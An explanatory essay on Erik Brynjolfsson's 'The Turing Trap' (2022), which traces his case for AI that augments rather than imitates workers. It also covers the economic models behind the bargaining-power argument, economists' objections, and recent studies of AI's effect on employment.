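# Erik Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" and his warning against AI that imitates people

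## What Brynjolfsson argued before 2022

"The Turing Trap" is a 2022 essay in which the American economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned against building artificial intelligence to imitate people. Brynjolfsson studies how information technology affects productivity, companies and their workers. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1990 until 2020, then moved to Stanford, where he directs the Digital Economy Lab. When the essay appeared, he was known mainly as an optimist because of two books he had written with Andrew McAfee, a colleague at MIT, though those books already contained some of the essay's advice.

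### The basic terms

The essay takes its name from the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with unseen partners, and a machine passes if the questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Many people came to treat passing the test as the final goal of artificial intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 that a computer would pass it by 2029, according to a discussion of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's forecasts in the online magazine Law & Liberty.

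Automation means using a machine to do a task in place of a person, while augmentation means using one to let a person do more, or do something new. The ticket machine in a car park automates the attendant's job of taking money. An electric drill augments a carpenter, who still decides where to drill but can make many more holes.

A machine that automates a task can either lower or raise the demand for workers. Economists call it a substitute for labour if it lowers that demand and a complement if it raises it. Suppose a laundry buys washing machines, which automate the scrubbing. If the owner then lets people go, the machines have substituted for labour. But if cheaper washing brings in so many customers that the owner hires more people to iron and deliver than used to scrub, the machines have complemented labour.

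### *Race Against the Machine*

The first of the two books came out in 2011, when the American economy was growing again but companies were still not hiring. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) began their summary of the book, *Race Against The Machine*, with this puzzle. "Companies brought new machines in, but not new people," they wrote. Unemployment had risen by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009, the largest rise since the war. By 2010, investment in equipment and software was back to 95% of its peak.

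People offered three explanations for the lack of jobs. The first was that the business cycle had weakened demand and jobs would return with growth. The second was stagnation, meaning that the economy had run short of powerful new ideas. The third, which the writer Jeremy Rifkin had called "the end of work" in 1995, was that technology was permanently displacing people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the business cycle was only part of the explanation. They agreed with the stagnationists that median income had stopped growing robustly, but they thought this was because innovation had sped up so much that it had left many people behind. They agreed with Rifkin that the change was profound but did not share his pessimism.

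Their evidence that progress was speeding up was a series of surprising advances. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used driving in traffic as their example of a task that computers could not take over, but Google now had a driverless car. IBM's Watson had won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. To explain why progress kept surprising people, Brynjolfsson and his co-author borrowed a fable from Kurzweil about an inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about four billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field, which he can still supply. On the second half of the board, the debt grows beyond what he can supply. They argued that computing power had been doubling for decades and was now reaching that half.

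The book's core diagnosis was that skills and institutions do not double every couple of years. Technology raised output but did not guarantee that everyone would share in it, and the recent gains had gone to some skill groups, to "superstars" and probably to owners of capital. In WBUR's *Race Against Machine* (2012), Brynjolfsson said the economic pie had grown but the gains were going to a shrinking part of the population.

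Later events weakened parts of this argument. The authors wrote that the challenge of automatic driving had "largely been met", which was years too early. American unemployment fell for most of the following decade, to around 3.5% in late 2019, as one would expect if the business cycle had caused most of the earlier unemployment. Brynjolfsson kept the argument about who gains, which did not rest on the unemployment figures.

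In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised people to race with machines instead of against them. They reasoned that computers win at routine processing and arithmetic but lack intuition and creativity and cope badly outside a predefined domain, so people are strongest where computers are weak. To make the partnership work, they wanted entrepreneurs to invent new kinds of organisation that combine cheap technology with the growing number of mid-skilled workers looking for work. They also wanted the United States to invest in education, as it had slipped from first to tenth in the world in its share of college graduates. The book's recommendations included higher pay and more accountability for teachers, more skilled immigration, fewer barriers to new businesses and more money for basic research.

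One item on that list, a cut in payroll taxes, was meant to encourage employers to hire people rather than buy machines. The other proposals were meant to help people and firms adapt to whatever machines came along. The authors asked nothing of the people who design the machines. They ended the summary "hugely optimistic".

### *The Second Machine Age*

The sequel, *The Second Machine Age*, was published in January 2014 and had far more readers. An MIT Better World article of the same name called it a *New York Times* best seller and reported its main comparison, between computers and the steam power that began to reshape the economy in the eighteenth century. Machines took on physical tasks in the first machine age, and in the second they would automate or augment mental ones.

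Brynjolfsson and McAfee divided the consequences into "bounty" and "spread". Bounty was the growth in the volume, variety and quality of what people can have. Much of it is not counted in gross domestic product, to which a free online encyclopedia, for example, adds almost nothing. Spread was growing inequality in income and wealth. They attributed it to technology, which raised the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, moved income from labour to capital, and let the best performer in a field serve the whole market and collect most of its rewards.

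The advice fills chapters 12 to 14. Chapter 12 is for individuals and draws on freestyle chess, in which people and computers may team up. Amateurs who were good at working with their machines had beaten both grandmasters and stronger computers. The authors advised workers to cultivate what computers then did poorly: coming up with new ideas, recognising patterns in a wide frame and the more complex kinds of communication. Chapter 13 is for governments. It covers schools, start-ups, the matching of workers to jobs, research, infrastructure, immigration and taxes on things like pollution, and most of it would have been familiar to readers of the 2011 book.

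Chapter 14 considers a more distant future, when machines might do so much that these measures no longer suffice. The authors weighed a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, but preferred a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low earnings, because it preserves an incentive to work. They also listed some wilder ideas, including a national mutual fund that would give every citizen a share of the country's capital and a label for goods "made by humans". Another idea was for governments to use taxes, regulation, contests and similar incentives to steer technical change towards machines that augment human ability instead of substituting for it, and towards new goods and services instead of savings on labour.

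The proposal was already there in 2014, in nearly the same terms Brynjolfsson would use eight years later, including the link between augmentation and new products. But it was only one entry in a list that the authors offered to get people thinking, without committing themselves to any of it, and they made no separate case for it. The book's main advice to readers was to learn to work with the machines.

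Reviewers in 2014 mostly liked the book. The *Financial Times* shortlisted it for business book of the year, and *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine from the authors' university, judged it relevant to governments, workers and families as well as to business. The *Washington Post*'s reviewer admired how it combined economics and other disciplines in an accessible story, but was much less impressed by its remedies, describing them as "perfectly reasonable" but taken straight from the talking points that technology executives had been bringing to the capital for years.

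That criticism is fair to chapter 13. A technology company would welcome more skilled immigrants, more graduates, more public research and lighter rules for start-ups at someone else's expense, and none of these would require it to build anything differently. The criticism is less fair to chapter 14, which raises the idea of using taxes to steer invention. Technology executives were not lobbying for that at the time, but a reviewer could easily miss the idea because of where it appears in the book.

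Brynjolfsson had discussed the theme in a 2013 TED talk, "The key to growth? Race with the machines", and was called a "techno-optimist" for it. He preferred "mindful optimist", and pointed out that he had ended the talk by saying that technology is not destiny and that we shape our destiny.

### From skills to power

AI improved quickly in the years after the books. Undark's *Five Questions for Erik Brynjolfsson* (2017) reported that the speed of progress had surprised even Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who wrote *The Second Machine Age*, and mentioned AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten champions at the board game Go. Their advice to "race with the machine" is comforting as long as people stay strong where computers are weak, and each surprise left fewer areas where that was true.

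Brynjolfsson also changed his audience. His books had told workers to adapt to machines, but in 2018, four years before the essay, he addressed the people who make them. In an invited talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main gatherings of machine-learning researchers, he challenged them to build systems that extend human abilities and do not merely imitate them.

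In the same year he also developed an argument about power, which the books had mostly not discussed. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, started from the economist Friedrich Hayek's observation that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people on the spot, such as a shopkeeper who knows what the neighbours like. Human brains can also process only so much. Anyone running something large therefore had to leave some decisions to other people, which limited how far power could be concentrated. Networks, sensors and AI weaken both constraints.

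They made the point with a small model. A wholesaler and a local retailer put in effort *L*<sub>W</sub> and *L*<sub>R</sub>, and the store's revenue is the square root of the two multiplied together. Effort *L* costs whoever makes it ½*L*². At first each side knows something essential, so they bargain and split the revenue in half. Each bears the full cost of its own effort but collects only half of what that effort brings in, so both hold back a little. If the wholesaler's data systems then give it the retailer's knowledge of the local market, it no longer has to share the revenue. It can specify the most efficient amount of work and pay the retailer just enough to cover the cost of doing it.

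| | Retailer has the local knowledge | Wholesaler has it too |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by each side | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total revenue | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total surplus (revenue minus cost of effort) | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | 3/32 | 1/4 |
| Retailer's revenue | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Retailer's surplus | 3/32 | 0 |

Revenue doubles and the total surplus grows by a third, so the new technology is an improvement by the usual standard of efficiency. But the retailer takes in the same amount of money as before, works twice as hard for it and has nothing left over. The retailer has lost bargaining power, which is the ability to obtain a share of income, or a say in decisions, because others lose something if you withdraw. Copying what the retailer knew was enough to cause this loss, even though nobody has automated the retailer's labour and the shop is busier than ever.

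The result assumes that the wholesaler can leave the retailer with only enough to cover its costs. If several wholesalers with equally good data competed for the same shopkeeper, the shopkeeper would keep some of the surplus. As a real example, Brynjolfsson and Benzell used Walmart, famous for its logistics systems, which opened a store in Independence, Iowa, in the 1980s. In its first full year, the store sold $10 million of goods while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million, and over the next four years a dozen local businesses closed. The example shows how much trade a large, efficient chain can take from small shops, but not how much of the chain's advantage came from information and how much from size and low prices.

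As remedies, they considered weaker patent and trade-secret protection for proprietary data systems, collective bargaining on behalf of the people whose data companies use, and special taxes on superstar firms, whose owners they compared to lottery winners. These measures would change who owns the technology or who gets the proceeds. They did not include steering what inventors build, which Brynjolfsson had listed in 2014, in chapter 14, and was urging on AI researchers in the spring of 2018. The argument about augmentation was still separate from the one about power that year.

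Brynjolfsson returned to the subject of power in "Big AI can centralize decision-making and power, and that's a problem", written with Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, who had spent his career building AI. The paper came out of an open call that UNESCO and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, launched in 2021. Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi (2023) published it with 17 other chapters in *Missing Links in AI Governance*. Brynjolfsson and Benzell had written about digital technology in general, for makers of intellectual-property policy. The paper with Ng was about large AI systems and was meant for people who wanted to govern AI.

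In the chapter just before theirs, the computer scientist Adji Bousso Dieng complained that the field's drive to make machines perform human-like tasks had benefited a few people and harmed many in marginalised communities. Dieng also objected that the cost of training large models, $100 million in one recent example, was putting the technology in the hands of those who could pay. Dieng wanted researchers to stop modelling human tasks and work with experts on problems such as climate and health. The volume thus already contained complaints about both imitation and concentrated power, and Brynjolfsson later argued in "The Turing Trap" that imitation causes power to concentrate.

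## The argument of the 2022 essay

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson combined two ideas he had kept separate in 2018. The first is that AI researchers should extend human abilities, and the second is that people lose power when someone else can own their knowledge. The essay appeared in the spring issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

Brynjolfsson was writing about human-like AI, meaning AI built to reproduce abilities people already have. He avoided the phrase "human-level AI" because intelligence has many dimensions. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has a better short-term memory, but people beat both at most other things.

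Brynjolfsson argued that automation creates less value than augmentation and moves income from workers to owners. Machines also take over the knowledge that gave workers their bargaining power, and economic power then turns into political power. Even so, the people who decide what to build favour automation.

### Who gains

Automation and augmentation both raise labour productivity, the value that people produce per hour of work. But no economic law guarantees everyone a share of the gain. When a machine can do a worker's task, an hour of that worker's time is worth less to an employer, and more of the gain goes to the people who own or design the machine. A machine that lets the worker do more, such as a bulldozer in place of a shovel, makes the hour worth more, and an employer will pay more for it.

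Brynjolfsson believed that augmentation had mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, citing a more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820. But he was worried by the more recent decline in labour's share of the economy and by the fall, over forty years, in the average real wage of Americans with only a high school education. He blamed changes in how technology was used more than any other cause, including trade.

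One of his examples shows a gap in this reasoning. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and airlines employed more pilots because many more people wanted to fly. But the engines saved labour on each journey, as washing machines do in a laundry, so pilots could have lost out if demand had grown less.

Brynjolfsson knew that the outcome depends on more than whether a machine imitates a person. In the Brookings Institution's *The Turing Trap*, a public conversation with the economist Anton Korinek in November 2022, he listed six factors: whether the machine substitutes for labour, whether it complements labour, how much more people buy when prices fall, how their spending changes as they get richer, how the supply of labour responds to wages, and how firms reorganise. He conceded in the essay that most technologies both augment and substitute for labour, but for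 most of it he treated automation as if it lowered the demand for workers.

### Clay pots and bookshops

To show that automation also creates less value, Brynjolfsson turned to Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend who was said to have made statues that moved and spoke. He imagined that Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago to do every job the Greeks then had, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, mending carts and chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure and unlimited free pots, but they would have been far less healthy and well off than people are now. Most of the value created since then has come from things that no ancient king could buy at any price. Citing the economist David Autor and two colleagues, Brynjolfsson added that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

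His modern example was Amazon. If Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops, he would have cut costs a little. Instead, Amazon changed what a bookshop is by offering a far larger selection, customer reviews and shopping from home at any hour.

These examples make a good case that new products are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones, but they are weaker evidence that workers benefit. In the Daedalus story, Brynjolfsson assumes that the Greeks would have invented nothing with their free time. New occupations may have grown because machines augmented people, but also because automation elsewhere freed people to take them up. Amazon most obviously augmented its customers rather than its workers.

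Brynjolfsson also thought that automating a whole job was usually very hard. A program might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the US government's database of occupations listed 26 other tasks for radiologists, such as comforting a worried patient. He reported from his own research that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of 950 occupations, but could not do all of the tasks in any of them.

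For that research, reported in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) used the same database, which broke 964 occupations into 18,156 tasks and linked these to 2,069 more general activities. They paid online workers to rate each activity from one to five on 23 statements about what makes work suitable for machine learning. Average scores for occupations ranged from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges. Economists scored 3.46, almost exactly the mean. The researchers concluded that "few if any" occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks, a slightly weaker claim than the essay's "zero".

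This finding applies to machine learning as it stood in about 2017. The raters judged whether work looked suitable, but nobody tested a machine on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues said they were looking at near-term opportunities and the statements would need updating as the technology improved. The language models that now write reports and code came later, so the study does not show how many jobs AI could do today.

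### Who owns what workers know

Brynjolfsson's explanation of bargaining power starts from a point he made with Benzell in 2018, that owners depend on what other people know. That knowledge is inalienable, meaning that nobody can remove it from a worker's head or buy ownership of it. But once someone puts it into a database or an AI model, a company can own it, copy it and collect it in one place.

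This rests on a theory that the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from 1986 on. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract does not cover. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduced ownership to the right to keep other people from using an asset, and used an example about a yacht to show why that right matters.

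A chef can spend 100 learning a style of cooking that is worth 240 to a rich customer, but only on board a particular yacht. The yacht also needs a skipper, who is easy to replace. The chef, customer and skipper cannot sign a contract in advance, so they bargain after the chef has paid for the training, and everyone whose consent is essential gets an equal share.

- If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the customer. The chef's share is 240 ÷ 3 = 80, which is less than the training costs, so the chef does not train.
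- If the customer owns the yacht, the chef and the customer can hire another skipper. The chef's share is 240 ÷ 2 = 120, so the training is worthwhile.

The skipper does the same work in both cases but can claim a third of the money only by owning the yacht. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, compared assets to bargaining chips. He explained that Grossman and Hart equated power with control over things other than people, because a person's skills always belong to that person. Nobody can therefore leave the chef out of the bargain, even if the chef owns nothing.

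The same story can illustrate what Brynjolfsson feared. If someone records the chef at work and builds a machine that cooks the same dishes, the machine's owner takes the chef's place in the bargain and collects the 120. A chef who expected this would not have paid for the training.

This is the oldest part of the essay's argument. As a graduate student at MIT, Brynjolfsson worked with Hart, and Hart and Moore thanked him in their article. His *An Incomplete Contracts Theory of Information, Technology and Organization* (1991) applied the theory to computers, and *Information Assets, Technology and Organization* (1994) treated information as an asset that someone can own. This part of the argument also has the firmest theoretical basis, although Brynjolfsson summarised the theory in a paragraph and gave no model of AI.

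Three years later, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) supplied a model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. It has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. All three decide how much effort to invest and then bargain over the proceeds. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the business as a whole does best when they also own the cafés, because a manager who could carry on alone has more reason to invest.

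If AI lets headquarters acquire the knowledge, it can run the cafés together. Let *λ* be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and *α* the fraction of the ordinary return that a manager could get alone. The part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is then proportional to *λ*/6 if headquarters owns the café and to 1/6 + *α*/2 if the manager does. Headquarters' own incentive is stronger when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more whenever

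*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If a manager could get half the return alone, joint direction would have to multiply the return by more than 2.5. This threshold rises when headquarters cannot keep track of all its cafés, and doubles if headquarters can handle only half of them. AI that processes more information lowers the threshold.

The cookie chain Mrs. Fields was an early real-world example. In the 1980s its headquarters built software that scheduled when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan."

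Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also spread knowledge outwards, for example by giving a small restaurant the forecasting skills of a large chain. Brynjolfsson had allowed for this in the essay, writing that codified knowledge "enables (though does not demand)" a greater concentration of power. An earlier draft lacked the words in brackets.

### Why it would be a trap

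If lower wages were the only problem, a government could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone else. Brynjolfsson agreed that even a fully automated economy could, in principle, share its output widely, but he doubted that the sharing would last.

Workers who feel cheated can strike or find another job, which hurts their employer, but people who live on payments from the owners of machines have nothing to withhold. Korinek asked at the Brookings Institution whether it would be better to free people from work than to augment them. Brynjolfsson answered that many people find work fulfilling, but he called bargaining power "really the key one" among his reasons. Without it, he said, people would depend on other people's benevolence.

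Brynjolfsson then argued that people with concentrated wealth tend to acquire political power, so those who would have to pay for redistribution would also have the most say over whether it happened. The situation is a trap because workers lose both their income and their political power, which leaves them no way to improve their position. If they lost only their income, they could vote to repair the damage later.

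Brynjolfsson compared this with free trade. Economists had recommended opening markets to make countries richer and then compensating the workers and regions that lost out. The winners gained power and reneged on the compensation. Many workers ended up worse off, and their anger helped bring back tariffs.

The warning depends on a link between wealth and political power that Brynjolfsson mostly asserted. He supported it with little more than a remark attributed to the American judge Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or great concentrations of wealth but not both. The history of trade supports his claim that people who lose out may never receive the compensation they were promised. It is weaker evidence for a permanent trap, because the people who lost from trade could still vote, and their backlash changed policy.

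Brynjolfsson and Hitzig later described how the link might work. Very profitable companies can spend more on lobbying, and companies whose AI systems select and summarise information can influence public debate. People may also invest less in education if it no longer pays, and then take less part in politics, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig called this an open question.

Brynjolfsson did not think augmentation would protect people forever. He told Korinek that people might remain indispensable for a few decades. After that, he said, they would need institutions that gave them power even though the economy could run without them. He did not expect this to be the challenge in 2022 "or even 2030".

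### Why people choose automation anyway

Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, managers and policy-makers each have reasons to favour automation, so companies may not choose augmentation without encouragement, even if it creates more value.

Philosophers long claimed that computers would never do certain things, such as play chess, translate languages or write poems, and technologists took each claim as a challenge. Imitation also suits university research, because a professor who needs a project for a graduate student can pick something people already do, knowing that it is possible and useful. It is much harder to think of a worthwhile task that neither people nor machines have ever done.

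The simplest way for managers to use a machine is to replace a worker with it and leave the rest of the business unchanged. They can then measure whether the machine does the task better or more cheaply. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also like businesses that can grow without hiring. Policy-makers add to the pressure to automate, mainly by taxing labour more heavily than capital.

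Brynjolfsson also argued, more generally, that markets can be relied on to produce efficient results only under certain conditions, one of which is that transactions don't harm outsiders. When people lose their jobs, their families and towns suffer too, sometimes through alcoholism, crime or opioid abuse. Employers bear none of this harm, so they have too little reason to avoid causing it.

That is a sound reason to expect some excess automation. His account of technologists and managers is plausible and draws on years of working with both. But he did not measure how much research or investment went into automation, so his claim that there was too much in practice is an assertion.

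Brynjolfsson wanted a better balance between using AI to automate work and using it to augment people. He did not want to slow technology down, and told Korinek that he would love it to go even faster. He welcomed the automation of dangerous, dull and dirty work. He also did not want officials to decide which inventions augment people, because he doubted that anyone could tell in advance.

### What was new

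At the Brookings Institution, Brynjolfsson traced the theme back to *Race Against the Machine*. But he said that he had "completely changed" his mind about the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. He now compared passing it to a magician making a woman float, which proves that people can be fooled, not that anyone has overcome gravity. He had held the earlier opinion as a teenager, so the remark is not evidence that his views changed after 2014.

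The differences from *The Second Machine Age* lie elsewhere:

| | 2014 book | 2022 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Growing inequality in income and wealth | A lasting loss of economic and political power |
| People asked to change | Mainly workers and governments | AI researchers, managers and policy-makers |
| Redistribution | A negative income tax if machines came to do most work | Doubt that the people in control would keep paying |

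Brynjolfsson's main recommendation in 2022 was to steer invention towards augmentation, which had been one idea in a list in 2014. He asked researchers to replace the Turing test with new benchmarks that would encourage augmentation.

Brynjolfsson's views changed most on redistribution. In 2014 he and McAfee had turned to income support for the distant day when machines might do nearly everything. By 2022 he thought people could rely on it least in that situation, and he had come to distrust a plan to let people become unnecessary and support them afterwards. He still suggested larger tax credits for people on low wages, which, like the negative income tax, would top up their earnings.

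## Economists' objections and the evidence from work

At the Brookings Institution in November 2022, Korinek sympathised with Brynjolfsson's essay but raised two objections. The first was that an industry will tend to go through augmentation before automation. Much production takes several steps, all necessary. If machines take over some of the steps, the others become more valuable, and the people who still do them gain. But once machines take over the last step, nobody needs those people. His second objection was that the trap might be unavoidable in the long run, because the abilities of the human brain are finite.

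Brynjolfsson accepted most of this. A tractor still needs a driver, he said, but someone may later automate the driving too. He added that the line between automation and augmentation is hard to draw, because a machine can replace labour in one part of a business and make it more valuable in another. He therefore did not want officials to judge inventions in advance, but the same difficulty is a problem for his advice to AI researchers. A researcher who follows that advice may build something that augments people for ten years and then replaces them.

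Korinek also objected that AI could free people from work instead of augmenting them. He said that economists usually treat work as a burden, and that paid labour has been the main source of income for only about 250 years. Governments would then have to radically reform how they distribute income.

Brynjolfsson replied that places where jobs have disappeared and people live on disability or welfare payments have some of the highest death rates from opioids, alcohol and suicide. This is weak evidence about a rich society that chose to work less, because the comparison does not separate the loss of work from the poverty that came with it. His argument about bargaining power is a better answer because it holds even if people would be happy without jobs, but workers would lose that power once machines could do every step.

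Four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he thought that day was a few decades away and would not come by 2030. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told him that machines might do most of what people can do by 2029. Brynjolfsson guessed it would take somewhat longer, and pointed to childcare, elder care, teaching and deliveries as work that only people could do.

### The Turing Transformation

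Korinek was concerned with the last step that people can do. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) looked at steps that only a few people can do, and argued that automating them can open better work to the many people who lack the skill.

In their model, a firm's product requires two tasks. If *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the amounts done of each, output is

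*Y* = min(*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>),

so extra work on one task is useless without the same amount of the other. Task 1 needs a scarce skill, while anyone can do task 2. Each worker has two hours to spend and can earn *w* an hour elsewhere. Suppose that *w* = 0.2 and that there are three workers for every skilled one (*α* = 3).

Without AI, a skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces output worth 1. The firm has to pay at least 0.4 for the two hours, and possibly as much as 1 because the skill is scarce. The other two workers are too slow at task 1 to be worth hiring, so they earn 0.4 elsewhere. Having a skilled worker do only task 1 and an unskilled one only task 2 is not worthwhile, because poor coordination would waste a fraction *β* = 0.4 of the output.

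Now suppose AI can do task 1 at a cost of *c* = 0.2 per unit of output. Any worker can then spend both hours on task 2. That would yield 2 units, but coordination losses reduce it to 1.2, and the AI costs a fifth of what remains. Each worker therefore brings in

2(1 − *β*)(1 − *c*) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

If workers receive all of this, the two unskilled workers more than double their income and the skilled one loses at most 0.04, so a machine that only imitates a human skill makes most of the workers much better off.

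The result depends on that condition. Agrawal and his co-authors reasoned that pay would rise because everyone's labour would now be in demand. The last column of the table shows what would happen if firms could still hire people for what they earn elsewhere.

| | Without AI | With AI, workers get the surplus | With AI, firms pay the outside wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 0.4 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
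| Each unskilled worker | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| Left for the owners | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 1.68 |

In that case the unskilled workers gain nothing and the skilled worker's income may fall by more than half. A company that was the only supplier of the AI could also take the unskilled workers' gain. If it raised *c* from 0.2 to two-thirds, each unskilled worker would be back at 0.4. Agrawal and colleagues left open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to do such things, which was Brynjolfsson's concern. Their model shows that imitation need not lower wages, but it does not resolve his argument about power.

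One result even supports him, because it shows that AI can weaken workers' position when nobody uses it. If all workers have the skill (*α* = 1), using AI would be wasteful, because a worker produces 1 without it and only 0.96 with it. But a firm that could switch to AI and pay 0.4 would keep 0.56, so it has no reason to pay more than 0.44 to a worker who doesn't use AI.

Agrawal and colleagues gave the real example of London's taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps now give anyone that skill for free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but many other people could start driving passengers. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. Those numbers don't show how many hours the new drivers work or what they earn after Uber, which owns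 the dispatch system, takes its share. Driving is also the last step in Korinek's sense, and a driverless car automates it.

In their Brookings version, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also argued that augmentation can widen inequality. Computers and the internet did many things no person could do, and they mainly helped people who were already well educated and well paid. Clerks, bookkeepers and factory workers who did routine tasks lost out. Brynjolfsson could reply that these workers lost out because computers automated their tasks, and Agrawal and colleagues admitted that many people call computerisation automation. But if economists cannot agree on how to classify the computer after decades of use, AI researchers are unlikely to be able to classify a new system in advance.

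Their advice to researchers was nearly the opposite of Brynjolfsson's. He wanted AI that exceeds what people can do alone. They suggested looking for the skills that earn some people unusually high incomes, then building machines that let many more people benefit from those skills.

### Who controls the machines

Bernardo Gonçalves, a researcher at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing who has written a book on Turing's test, thought Brynjolfsson should blame the economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation rather than a thought experiment from 1950. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) pointed out that machines were imitating people long before Turing. Nineteenth-century knitting frames copied the work of textile craftsmen more quickly and cheaply. Saying that a frame augmented its operator overlooks the several other people who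 lost their living.

Gonçalves also disputed the essay's use of Amazon as a model of augmentation. He asked whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and thought it unclear whether its warehouse machines augment the workers or the other way around. This is a good objection, because a company can create a lot of value without giving its workers more power.

Gonçalves and Brynjolfsson agreed that ownership matters, and in 2018 Brynjolfsson had proposed ways to change who profits from data. They differed on what has to come first. Gonçalves wanted democratic control over the technology. Brynjolfsson feared that people no longer needed for production would be too weak to win or keep it. Gonçalves did not explain how they would do so.

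### Help for beginners in a call centre

Both Brynjolfsson and his critics can find support in *Generative AI at Work*, a study he published in 2025 with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It examined the introduction of an AI assistant at a software-support call centre where calls averaged more than 30 minutes. The assistant suggested in real time what workers should say, and they could follow or ignore it. According to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's summary, new and less skilled workers became much more productive, while the best workers gained little or nothing. The weaker workers showed signs of learning what their better colleagues would have done.

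Brynjolfsson regards this kind of software as augmentation, because the customer still talks to a person. He had already told Korinek that workers with less experience benefited the most from it. Agrawal and colleagues classified it as automation, because the machine works out the right answer, which skilled people already do. They counted it as a Turing Transformation.

The study also fits the essay's argument about who owns knowledge. If the software passes on what the best workers would say, their employer has some of their knowledge in a form it can keep and copy. The beginners are more productive, but that does not guarantee them higher pay or even a job. Rost and Stephany point out in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) that a firm whose junior employees become more productive may need fewer of them for the same amount of work.

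### Young workers since ChatGPT

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied employment using records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks language models could affect, and compared employment by age group from the release of ChatGPT onwards.

The first version, published in August 2025, found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the gap at 19%. They had revised their methods, so this figure is not comparable with the 13%, but on the new measure the gap had grown from 15% a year earlier.

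Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The 19% is this relative gap, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss many more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

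The researchers also used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where it mostly complements workers. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks. Where it complements workers, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced people. This is roughly what one would expect from Brynjolfsson's essay, and the pattern remained in the 2026 revision.

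The classification behind this pattern is uncertain because people use the same model in different ways. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that just over half of the conversations on its website were augmenting, while most requests sent to Claude by other software were automating. An occupation can therefore look augmented in the website data even as employers automate it with their own programs.

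### Did AI cause it?

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method.

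The main dispute is about timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), which includes three researchers affiliated with Brynjolfsson's lab, used monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. People in highly exposed occupations, such as programmers, normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than people in occupations such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and shrank as interest rates rose. Once the researchers took interest rates into account, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

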